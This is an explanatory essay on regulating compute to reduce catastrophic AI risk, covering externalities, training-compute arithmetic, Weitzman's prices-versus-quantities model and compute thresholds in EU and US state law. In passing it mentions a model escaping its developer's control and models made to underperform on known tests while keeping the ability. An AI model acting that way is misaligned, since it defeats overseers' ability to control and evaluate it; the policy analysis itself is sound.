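# Is computing power the right thing to regulate to reduce catastrophic AI risk?

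## Targets and instruments: the background

Rules that regulate computing power, or compute, are of two kinds. Most existing ones use compute to decide which AI models a law applies to. Under these rules, a developer that trains a model with more than a set number of calculations takes on extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan. Other proposals would limit or tax compute itself. "Compute" can mean either the chips or the number of calculations they do, and regulators count the two differently.

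Suppose a regulator expects that, perhaps in two years, some model will let a small group without specialist training build a biological weapon. The regulator does not know which company will build the model or whether anyone will misuse it. A rule could still act on the chips and calculations used in training, on what the finished model can do in tests, on the company, or on the harm once it has happened. Economists call what a rule acts on its target. They treat the rule's form (a tax, a limit, a licence, a lawsuit after the fact) as a separate choice, the choice of instrument.

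American lawmakers have converged on a rough figure for "catastrophic". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law on the most powerful, or frontier, models. The law concerns foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the same figures in a draft federal bill, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The number 50 is arbitrary, and a California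 State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the state's bill gives 100.

Catastrophic harm, then, means harm of at least this size. The definition has no upper limit, so a cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of property falls in the same class as a pandemic that kills millions.

### Why the developer bears only part of the loss

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people other than those who decide on it. The textbook case is factory smoke, which the economist Arthur Pigou used in 1920 to argue for taxes that make producers pay for the damage they do to others. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count catastrophic AI risk as an externality because private companies collect the gains from frontier development, while society and future generations bear the risk. They also count the fear that the risk causes and the cost of society's response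 to it, which people bear even if nothing goes wrong.

A developer bears some of the loss from a disaster through its share price, its reputation and the courts, but it cannot lose more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn $1 billion by releasing a model, and the release has a one in a thousand chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society is better off without the release unless the model brings its users very large benefits. But even if a court were certain to award full damages, the company's own expected loss is $100 million, a tenth of what it stands to earn, so it releases the model. This gap between the expected damage and the company's expected loss exists even when no one is reckless or misinformed, and it widens as the possible damage grows.

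### From chips to harm

Several steps separate the purchase of chips from a catastrophe. The chips carry out the training calculations, which produce a model with certain capabilities. The developer then deploys the model, with or without safeguards, and either someone misuses it or it does damage that nobody intended. Different people can observe different things at each step.

Chips are the easiest AI input to find. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that training at the frontier often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. A small number of firms dominate the key steps in making those chips. Sellers, cloud companies and governments can therefore learn who has a large cluster before any training starts, and they can refuse to supply someone. This is much harder with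 data or algorithms, which people can copy. However, an observer can learn little about how a cluster is used from the chips alone, because the same machines can train a new model or run an old one for customers.

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because they have to budget for the chip time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, lists this among the advantages of training compute as a regulatory target, and adds that a regulator can verify the figure afterwards. The figure doesn't account for the data, algorithms and skilled people that also go into a model, and a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same compute.

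Nobody can test a capability until a model has it. The developer sees the results first, from evaluations during or after training. A government or an outside tester sees them only if the developer chooses to grant access or a law compels it to. The results can also become outdated because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data) or access to software tools can add abilities after the test.

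Whether a dangerous capability leads to harm depends on who can use the model and what could stop them from misusing it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions the number, skill and willingness of malicious users, and how well society has prepared. A developer can monitor for misuse while the model stays on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people can run copies that it cannot monitor. Outsiders know least about how a company uses a model internally before release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

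Regulators care about harm, but a rule that responds only to observed harm comes too late to prevent it. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports may help prevent a second incident. A regulator could instead act on estimated harm by setting the highest probability of disaster it will accept, but Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates still highly unreliable. They call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk that is easy to measure early. They consider capability a better proxy that is harder to measure, and risk estimates the ideal basis for decisions if they were reliable.

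### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. Chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The distinction between total and speed matters because a slow cluster can reach any FLOP total if it runs for long enough.

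For today's language models a common rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text (a short word, or part of a longer one) on which it trains. When the model makes a prediction, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four more.

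At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the run takes 1.5 million seconds, or a little over 17 days. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the total to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the larger model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, and both are below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law.

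The rule of thumb covers only the main training run. Discarded test runs and later stages such as fine-tuning use additional computing power, and definitions differ on whether to count it. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers.

A rule about training compute does not cover inference compute, which a trained model uses when it answers requests. Producing a token takes only the prediction step, about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the 100-billion-parameter model takes around 2 × 10^14 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the training run. But *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) puts the traffic of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at 2.5 billion queries a day. Answering that many queries at this length, the model would use as much compute in 12 days as in its whole training.

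### What a rule can act on, and in what form

Faivre and Cen distinguish what a tax falls on from the legal form of the tax, and the same distinction applies to other rules. Five forms come up in the debate on AI. A price charges the company for each unit but lets it choose the quantity. A cap forbids anything above a fixed level. A trigger imposes duties once a condition is met. Approval requires the company to get permission first. Liability makes the company pay after harm has occurred.

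| Target | Price | Cap | Trigger | Approval | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Tax on computing power | Physical limit on how many chips can work together | Duties above 10^26 FLOP | Several parties must consent to a risky training run | – |
| Capability | – | Ban on superintelligence | Extra safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability | Permission before release | – |
| Company | One-time tax on large AI companies | – | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | – | – |
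| Harm | – | Highest acceptable probability of a fatal failure | Incident report within 15 days | – | Developer pays for its model's unintended actions |

Three of the triggers, those on compute, company and harm, are in a California law, SB 53. The capability trigger comes from developers' own policies, and Koessler and colleagues cite those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As an example of a cap on harm, Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation regulators can use such a number because they have long records of flights and failures, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes.

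The rest are proposals. Sastry and colleagues describe the limit on connections between chips and the shared control of training runs as possible mechanisms, but disagree among themselves on whether either would be desirable. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a September 2026 bill that would make the ban permanent. Senator Bernie Sanders also proposed the tax on companies, which they would pay in stock to start a public wealth fund. Two federal proposals compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) fill other cells. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's capabilities, or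 the inputs to its models, may grow, so a single clause could cap both capability and compute.

Some powers are hard to place in the grid. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary would issue these orders case by case, and a company could not predict when one would come.

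A few of the blanks have a reason. Capability has no natural unit, so a government would struggle to charge for it by the unit. Liability requires a harm, although a law could use compute or revenue to decide which developers face stricter liability.

### Threshold, cap and tax

The 10^26 FLOP figure in California's law is a threshold, though people often call it a limit. A developer may exceed it by any amount. Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a threshold at 10^26, it may train the model but takes on legal duties. Under a cap at 10^26, it may not train the model, however valuable the model would be or however much the company spends on safety. Under a tax of, say, one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, it may train the model if it pays $200 million, and will do so if it expects to earn more than that.

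The three also differ for smaller runs. Neither the threshold nor the cap affects the model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but its developer owes $6 million under the tax. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP has good reason to trim it to just below the cutoff under a threshold, and must do so under a cap. The tax has no cutoff, and the same trim saves the company about $5 million.

The regulator needs different knowledge to set each instrument. A tax should equal the marginal damage, the extra expected harm from one more unit. The economist Brian Albrecht adds in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the tax should also account for benefits to outsiders. If buying chips today makes chips cheaper for everyone later, the right tax could be lower than the damage suggests, or even a subsidy. To set a cap, the regulator needs to know the level at which to stop. The economist Martin Weitzman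 showed in 1974 that a regulator unsure of both costs and damage should choose between a cap and a tax based on how steeply costs and damage each rise. A threshold requires much less knowledge, since the regulator only has to believe that models above it deserve a closer look.

The motive for a compute tax also affects its rate. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the tax, describes advocates who want to slow AI down and to replace the income-tax revenue that automation might erode. A rate set to recover lost revenue could be much higher or lower than the marginal damage of a catastrophe.

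The harm from a mistake also depends on the instrument. Suppose compute is a poor guide to risk and a harmless model lands above 10^26 FLOP. With a threshold, the developer wastes some money on tests and paperwork. With a tax, the developer pays for damage the model will never do, and may drop the project if the profit was small. With a cap, nobody gets the model. If a dangerous model falls below the line, neither the threshold nor the cap applies, and the tax only makes the model slightly more expensive to train. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues accept compute thresholds as an initial filter but reject compute as the test of whether a risky activity may go ahead.

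## When a price beats a quantity limit, and when it does not

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) starts from the point that a government that knew everything relevant could get the same result from a tax or a cap. For compute, it could calculate the best amount and set that as the cap, or calculate the tax rate at which profit-seeking firms would choose that amount themselves. Both calculations need the same information, so if one instrument does better than the other, the reason must be something the government does not know.

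Weitzman disliked general preferences for either prices or quantity limits. He thought economists leaned towards prices and everyone else towards direct limits, and he found little in economic theory to support the economists' preference. One of his examples is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply some planes is wasteful, because some airlines can spare a plane much more cheaply than others. But a government that offers a price per flight cannot be sure how many planes the airlines will supply, and too few would be disastrous.

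### The model

Weitzman's formulas treat the regulated thing as a good, so air pollution enters them as clean air. For compute, the good is restraint, meaning the amount of compute, q, that developers forgo, measured down from some fixed level. Its benefit, B(q), is the harm it prevents, and its cost, C(q), is the value that developers and their customers give up. A tax on compute works as a price for restraint, because a developer saves the tax on every unit it forgoes. A cap on compute requires a fixed amount of restraint.

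Whether a price beats a quantity limit depends on how the benefit and cost of one more unit of restraint change as restraint increases. The slope of marginal benefit, B'', is negative because each further unit of restraint prevents less harm than the one before. Equivalently, each further unit of compute does more harm than the one before. If B'' is −6, marginal damage rises by 6 with each unit of compute. The slope of marginal cost, C'', is positive because developers give up their least valuable uses first.

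A government with full knowledge picks the q at which marginal benefit equals marginal cost. If it instead sets a tax at that common value, developers forgo every unit worth less to them than the tax and stop at the same q.

Now suppose the government has only an estimate of the cost. Developers know what compute is worth to them, or will find out. The government has to announce a single number, either a tax rate or a limit, and live with it for a while. Marginal cost then turns out higher or lower than the estimate by a shock u, which is zero on average and has variance s² (the average of u squared). Let q̂ be the best limit the government can set in advance, where expected marginal benefit equals expected marginal cost, and let k be the value of both at that point. Near q̂, Weitzman treats the two marginal curves as straight lines:

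marginal benefit = k + B''(q − q̂)

marginal cost = k + u + C''(q − q̂)

The best tax the government can set in advance is also k. Developers respond by restraining themselves until their actual marginal cost equals k, which gives:

q − q̂ = −u / C''

If compute proves more valuable than expected (u is positive), developers pay the tax on more units and restrain themselves less. Under the cap, restraint stays at q̂ whatever the value of u.

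The remaining step is to work out what this movement away from q̂ is worth. Adding up the marginal curves between the two points gives the change in benefit and the change in cost:

change in benefit = −ku/C'' + B''u² / (2C''²)

change in cost = −ku/C'' − u² / (2C'')

When the second line is subtracted from the first, the terms in k cancel. Averaging over all possible shocks then turns u² into s²:

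advantage of the tax = s²B'' / (2C''²) + s² / (2C'') = s²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

A positive result means the tax is better, and a negative one means the cap is. Since s² and C''² are always positive, the sign depends only on B'' + C''. The tax is therefore better if the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve, and the cap is better if it is less steep. More uncertainty about cost widens the gap between the two policies but doesn't change which is better.

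*Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) explains that a tax saves money because it produces more restraint when restraint is cheap and less when it is expensive. The tax also makes the amount of restraint vary, which does damage if marginal harm changes quickly with that amount.

### Two cases in numbers

Suppose C'' = 2 and the shock is either +4 or −4 with equal probability, so s² = 16. If harm rises steeply with compute, with B'' = −6, the formula gives 16 × (−6 + 2) / 8 = −8, so the cap is better. If harm rises gently, with B'' = −1, it gives 16 × (−1 + 2) / 8 = +2, so the tax is better.

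In the steep case, suppose a shock of +4 makes compute more valuable than the government expected. Under a tax of 20, developers use two more units than planned. The marginal cost of restraint falls from 24 to 20 over those units, so using them is worth 2 × 22 = 44. Marginal harm rises from 20 to 32, so using them causes 2 × 26 = 52 of harm. Society is therefore 8 worse off than under the cap. With a shock of −4, developers use two fewer units than planned, which costs them 36 and prevents only 28 of harm, so society again loses 8.

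In the gentle case developers respond the same way, since they react to the tax and their own costs, not to the harm. But after a shock of +4, the two extra units are worth 44 and do only 42 of damage. After a shock of −4, developers use two fewer units, which would have been worth 36 and done 38 of damage. The tax therefore beats the quantity limit by 2 in both cases.

Neither instrument is ideal once the shock has happened. A government that could see the shock of +4 coming would allow a little more compute, by an amount that depends on how steep the harm is:

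| After a shock of +4 | Steep harm (B'' = −6) | Gentle harm (B'' = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal increase in compute | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Increase under the tax | 2 | 2 |
| Increase under the cap | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under the tax, compared with the ideal | 9 | 0.67 |
| Loss under the cap, compared with the ideal | 1 | 2.67 |

Climate change is the usual example of marginal harm that rises slowly. Hsu notes in *Prices versus quantities*, an encyclopedia chapter on environmental law, that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than a century. One year's emissions therefore add only a little to the stock, and each extra tonne emitted that year does almost the same damage as the one before. This is a large part of why most economists prefer a carbon tax to a cap, though Hsu adds that a cap may be better if a tipping point is near. Weitzman's examples of steep marginal benefits include the level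 of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. Comparing AI with these cases requires evidence about harm that the model cannot provide.

The choice also depends on how steeply marginal cost rises. If most uses of compute are worth about the same to developers, marginal cost is nearly flat, and a tax set slightly wrong leads to far too much restraint or far too little. If marginal cost is very steep, as when capacity is fixed, developers end up at nearly the same amount under a tax or a limit. Weitzman thought the choice should then be based on other considerations, such as politics or ease of administration.

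### What else shifts the balance

In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about how dangerous AI will be does not by itself favor a cap on compute over a tax, although people who want a cap sometimes cite it. Suppose marginal harm is 10 higher than expected at every level of compute. Developers would not change how much compute they use in response under either instrument, so both would allow too much, and the average loss from the error would be the same.

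The answer changes if harm and cost tend to surprise the government together. Suppose a new training method makes compute more profitable and also more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would then use more compute at exactly the time when they should use less. With c as the covariance between the two surprises (the average of their product), the formula becomes:

advantage of the tax = s²B'' / (2C''²) + (s² − 2c) / (2C'')

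In the gentle case, the tax's advantage of 2 disappears once c reaches 4. This happens if marginal harm rises by only 1 whenever the value of compute rises by 4, and falls by 1 whenever it falls by 4. The tax's advantage grows if harm and value move in opposite directions, for instance because the new method makes models both more useful and safer.

Economists disagree about how much this correlation matters. Pizer and Prest accept that it could outweigh the relative slopes in theory, but say that nobody has shown it to matter in practice. Karp and Traeger argue in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* that new technology shifts both the cost and damage curves in climate policy, and that the relative size of these shifts is as important as the relative slopes. Their argument seems at least as relevant to AI, where the capability customers pay for can also make a model dangerous.

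The number of developers also matters. A single tax rate leads each developer to forgo the compute it values least, so the cuts happen where they cost least. A government that sets separate quotas has to guess where that is. In Weitzman's simplest version, which has n similar producers, the first term of the original formula is multiplied by r + (1 − r)/n, where r is the correlation between their cost shocks. The second term stays the same. With four developers whose costs are unrelated, the result in the steep case rises from −8 to +1, which favors the tax. With five developers and a correlation of 0.5, it is −3.2, which still favors the quota. Frontier developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their costs probably move together a good deal.

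Most of this advantage disappears if developers can trade their quotas. Weitzman mentions a proposal by the economist John Dales to fix the total and let firms buy and sell shares of it. Like a price, trading puts restraint where it costs least, so the comparison again depends on the slopes. With four unrelated developers and tradable quotas, the steep case gives −2, which favours the cap.

In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) extended the model to several governments choosing at once. He found that, if their uncertainties are independent, each government's best choice still follows the original rule, applied to its own benefits and costs. With a global risk, a country may count only its own share of the harm. If that share is a quarter in the steep case, the country's marginal benefit has a slope of −1.5. With a marginal cost slope of 2, it would choose a tax,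 even though a cap would be better given the slope of worldwide harm.

The difficulty of measurement can settle the choice between a price and a limit before these other considerations matter. To charge a tax, the government has to know how much of something each firm uses, but to enforce a limit, it only has to know whether each firm complies. Weitzman's example is an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby waterways. Nobody can easily record how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Where a pass-fail test is cheap and full measurement is expensive, a price may be at a serious disadvantage.

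### When the government doesn't know the slopes

Weitzman noticed that the formula is lopsided. With C'' = 2 and s² = 16, the tax can be at most 4 better than the cap, and only if marginal benefit is completely flat, but there is no limit to how much worse it can be. At B'' = −60, it is 116 worse. For the tax to have a very large advantage, both slopes would need to be close to zero, with marginal benefit the flatter of the two. A government unsure of the slopes might therefore choose a cap to avoid the worst mistakes.

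He supported this with a version of the model in which the government is also unsure how strongly firms respond to a price. This uncertainty makes the first term of the formula more negative. In the gentle case, the tax loses all its advantage if the standard deviation of the response is as large as its average.

Weitzman assumes the government has a probability for each possible cost curve. Hill, who works on climate policy, argues in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* (2024) that the science does not supply such probabilities. Hill therefore compares the instruments by their worst cases. If the government knows only upper and lower bounds on costs and slopes, the best cap is never worse than the best tax by this measure. If all it knows about the slope of marginal cost is that it is positive, and it is at all unsure how much restraint the tax will produce, the best cap is strictly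 better. Between this extreme and Weitzman's case, the answer depends on how much of the uncertainty the government can express as probabilities.

This result seems to favor a cap on compute, since reliable probabilities are hard to come by in AI too, but the way the proof works makes it less helpful for catastrophic risk. The cap and the tax do equally badly if costs are as high as they could be. The tax does worse if costs follow this highest curve up to the planned amount of restraint and then flatten out, as might happen if an expensive breakthrough makes further cuts cheap. Firms then cut much more than the government intended, and the extra cuts cost more than the harm they prevent. Hill's argument therefore counts against the tax because it can cause too much restraint. Someone who wants a cap because a tax might allow a disaster needs a different argument, such as that harm rises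 steeply with compute or that it tends to be greater when compute is more valuable.

### Assumptions behind the formula

Weitzman justifies using straight lines as an approximation by assuming that uncertainty about marginal cost is small, so firms stay close enough to q̂ for the curves to be nearly straight. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty*, an early response to this kind of model, used curved lines taken from data and errors that multiply the cost instead of adding to it. According to Pizer and Prest, later work with non-linear curves and other kinds of uncertainty has generally kept the basic result that steeper marginal benefits favour quantities. But if a modest error about cost could carry developers past a point where harm jumps, the slope of harm at q̂ is a poor guide to the damage.

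Weitzman also assumes that costs are convex, which here means that each further unit of restraint costs more than the last. Otherwise there may be no price that produces the amount the government wants. Training runs could break this assumption. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP would earn its developer $150 million before tax, and half a run would earn nothing. At a tax of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the developer would owe $100 million and train the model. At $2, it would owe $200 million and cancel the run. No tax rate would lead it to do half the run. Across hundreds of developers, these all-or-nothing decisions would roughly even out, but only a few companies train models at the frontier.

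Weitzman limited his comparison to a single price or a single quantity limit for practical reasons. In theory, the government could do better than either by announcing a schedule of taxes or limits, one for every situation that might arise. He thought such a schedule would be expensive to draw up, hard to understand, and out of date by the time it was finished. His comparison also doesn't cover a compute threshold like California's, which neither charges for each unit nor fixes the amount.

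The government in the model also cannot revise its policy quickly. If it could revise the tax or cap continually and firms adjusted at once, the slopes would no longer matter. Pizer and Prest study a case in between, where the government revises its policy every few years and firms can save permits for later or borrow from future ones. A cap can then do better than a tax whatever the slopes are, because firms start to respond as soon as they expect a change. In 2004, officials began debating tighter American limits on sulphur dioxide that would take effect in 2010. The price of existing permits moved straight away, since firms could keep them for the stricter years. A tax would have stayed the same until 2010. Expectations can also do harm. From 2006, the permit price fell as the government reconsidered the plan and the courts struck it down. Pizer and Prest conclude that a tax can be better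 if politics rather than new evidence drives the revisions.

A compute limit would need frequent revision if algorithms keep improving, so that the same compute yields more capability, and their result could therefore favour tradable compute permits. But letting developers save compute permits is riskier than letting emitters save carbon permits. The climate responds mainly to total emissions over many years, while a developer could save several years of compute permits and use them all on one enormous training run.

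### Combining a cap with a price

A government can combine a price with a quantity limit. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed doing this with tradable permits, a charge and a payment. As *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) describes it, the government issues a fixed number of permits. A firm that pollutes more than its permits allow pays a charge on each extra unit, and a firm that pollutes less receives a smaller payment for each unused permit. Because firms can trade, the permit price stays between the payment and the charge. The permits guard against very high pollution, while the payment gives firms a reason to cut further if doing so turns out to be cheap.

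The simplest version keeps only the upper price, which economists call a price ceiling or safety valve. The government caps the total but sells as many extra permits as firms want at a fixed, high price. In the steep case above, suppose it sets the cap half a unit tighter than the best pure cap and sells extra permits at 23. If the shock is −4, restraint costs less than expected, the cap holds, and the extra half unit of restraint is ideal. If the shock is +4, the cap alone would push the permit price to 25, so developers buy permits for one extra unit at 23. That puts them half a unit above the pure cap, which is again ideal. The loss is therefore zero in both cases, compared with 1 under the pure cap and 9 under a pure tax of 20.

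This works perfectly only because there are two possible shocks. With a range of shocks, one cap and one ceiling can only come close to the ideal result. Still, as Stranlund (2009) explains in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, the best combination is never worse than the best pure tax or the best pure cap, because the government can make the combination act as either one. It acts as a cap if the ceiling is so high that no firm would ever pay it, and as a tax if the cap is so tight that every firm pays the ceiling price.

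Stranlund also worked out how the best design depends on the harm. As in the example, the cap should be tighter than it would be without a price ceiling, and the ceiling should be higher than the best pure tax whenever marginal harm is rising. If marginal harm rises more steeply, the government should set a higher ceiling and issue more permits, so that firms use the ceiling less often. If marginal harm is flat, the best ceiling equals the best tax. Stranlund cites calculations for greenhouse gases in which firms would probably pay the ceiling price most of the time. A limit can also end up working like a tax by accident. Hsu describes a scheme in the Canadian province of Alberta that let companies pay 15 Canadian dollars per ton of carbon dioxide into a technology fund instead of holding a permit, and suggests that it was arguably more of a tax than a limit.

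The gain from combining the instruments can be small. Kennedy and colleagues simulated two polluting firms 30,000 times and compared total costs, including damage, with the lowest possible. Under a plain tax, total costs were on average less than 1% above the minimum, and always less than 13% above it. Roberts and Spence's combined scheme did better, but had little room to improve on the tax. However, the simulated conditions favored a tax, because marginal damage rose only an eighth as steeply as the firms' combined marginal cost. Kennedy and colleagues also found that the government has to know a lot about the spread of firms' actual costs to set the combined scheme's two prices and number of permits correctly.

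A ceiling also makes costs easier to predict. Under a plain cap, firms have to guess future permit prices when they invest, and *The Welfare Implications of Carbon Price Certainty* counts their wrong guesses as an extra cost of quantity limits. A price floor and ceiling together reduce this cost. *Smart Cap* (Karp and Traeger, 2021) instead proposes a cap that adjusts in response to the permit price, so that the government learns about costs from the market.

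For catastrophic risk, the most important detail is how many extra permits the government will sell. Hsu distinguishes hard price limits, which the government defends by buying and selling as many permits as necessary, from soft ones, where it stops after a certain number. With a hard ceiling, a developer that can afford the price may train a model of any size. A soft ceiling lets developers buy some extra permits if the government has underestimated the value of compute, but still limits the total.

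## The case for compute as a first filter

Unlike a tax or a cap, a compute threshold only has to identify the few models worth examining. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is currently the best metric for this, but that it should decide very little once those models have been identified.

### Why not start with a better measure?

Compute gives some indication of how dangerous a model could be because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text or other data. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. People are also likely to rely on it more, so its failures could do more harm. Heim and Koessler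 are cautious about this reasoning because each link, from compute to loss to capability to risk, is imperfect.

Their other arguments are practical. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so regulators can require them to protect the model from theft as soon as training begins. A cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the model's architecture or data. Training also costs more as compute increases. Heim and Koessler estimate that in 2024 the chip time for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and most startups.

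Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game. A developer can make a model do badly on a known test while keeping the ability the test is supposed to measure. But cutting training compute produces a weaker model unless the developer has better algorithms, which they regard as ordinary progress rather than evasion.

Measures that follow risk more closely than compute does are less practical as a first filter. Capability evaluations come too late to decide who has duties during training, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Effective compute adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms, but researchers don't agree on which performance measure to base the adjustment on. A regulator checking it might also need to see a company's algorithmic secrets.

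Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder metrics should trigger requirements that are cheaper and easier to reverse. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Regulators can require some precautions, such as strong cybersecurity, as soon as a model crosses the threshold, if the developer may drop them once the model turns out to be harmless.

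Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full ecological risk assessment. The European Union requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there to assess their systemic risks. Heim and Koessler would keep compute out of most other AI law, including rules on biased hiring tools, copyright, privacy and liability, because small models can cause those harms too.

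### When a crude trigger does little damage

A bad proxy matters less if little depends on it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of AI risks can justify delaying substantive rules, but they see it as a reason not to delay process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

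Casper and colleagues give the example of a duty to register any model whose compute or cost exceeds a threshold, which lets the government learn who is building the largest models. If the threshold is set wrong, some companies do more paperwork than intended, but Casper and colleagues call that burden practically negligible compared with the possible harms of AI.

That seems right for registration, but the argument deals only with harmless models above the line. A dangerous model below the line escapes the duty, however light it is. Casper and colleagues also recommend 15 process measures that together go well beyond registration, to independent risk assessments and monitoring after release. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out even the most burdensome of these measures. A smaller company just above the line may have made no such promise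 and may lack the staff to do the work.

Some opponents worry more that registration will lead to heavier regulation or liability. Casper and colleagues concede that reporting requirements can have this effect, but they think it would happen only if the reported information persuaded policymakers to act. They argue that a democracy shouldn't shield itself from such information.

### The thresholds in law

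President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold in October 2023, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts. Developers planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025.

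The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that they do if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025.

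A provider can rebut the presumption by submitting, with its notification, evidence that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its training data and number of users. Heim and Koessler approve of this because it lets better evidence override the compute figure.

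California's SB 53 has no such procedure. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, even if the model is harmless. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Only these larger companies face the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

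New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. New York's legislature originally wanted to identify large developers by their spending on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test.

### What a threshold does to incentives

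A developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on compliance costs all at once. Tax economists call such a jump a notch and expect people to bunch just below it.

Suppose a developer would ideally use an amount of compute x, which is above the threshold T, and compliance costs F. It can train at x and pay F, or stop at T and accept a weaker model. It stops at T if:

profit at x − profit at T < F

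Small cuts in compute cost the developer little, because it chose x as the point where more compute stops being worth the money. The loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the cut. If the loss is $160 million times the square of the share cut, halving the run costs the developer $40 million, but trimming it by 5% costs only $400,000.

If compliance costs $4 million, the developer will cut its training compute by up to 15.8% to avoid it. With the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, every developer whose ideal run is between 10^26 and about 1.19 × 10^26 FLOP will stop at the threshold. If the only duty is a registration that costs $40,000, the developer will cut compute by at most 1.6%. A lighter duty therefore distorts decisions less, though a duty that costs 100 times as much makes the largest worthwhile cut only ten times bigger.

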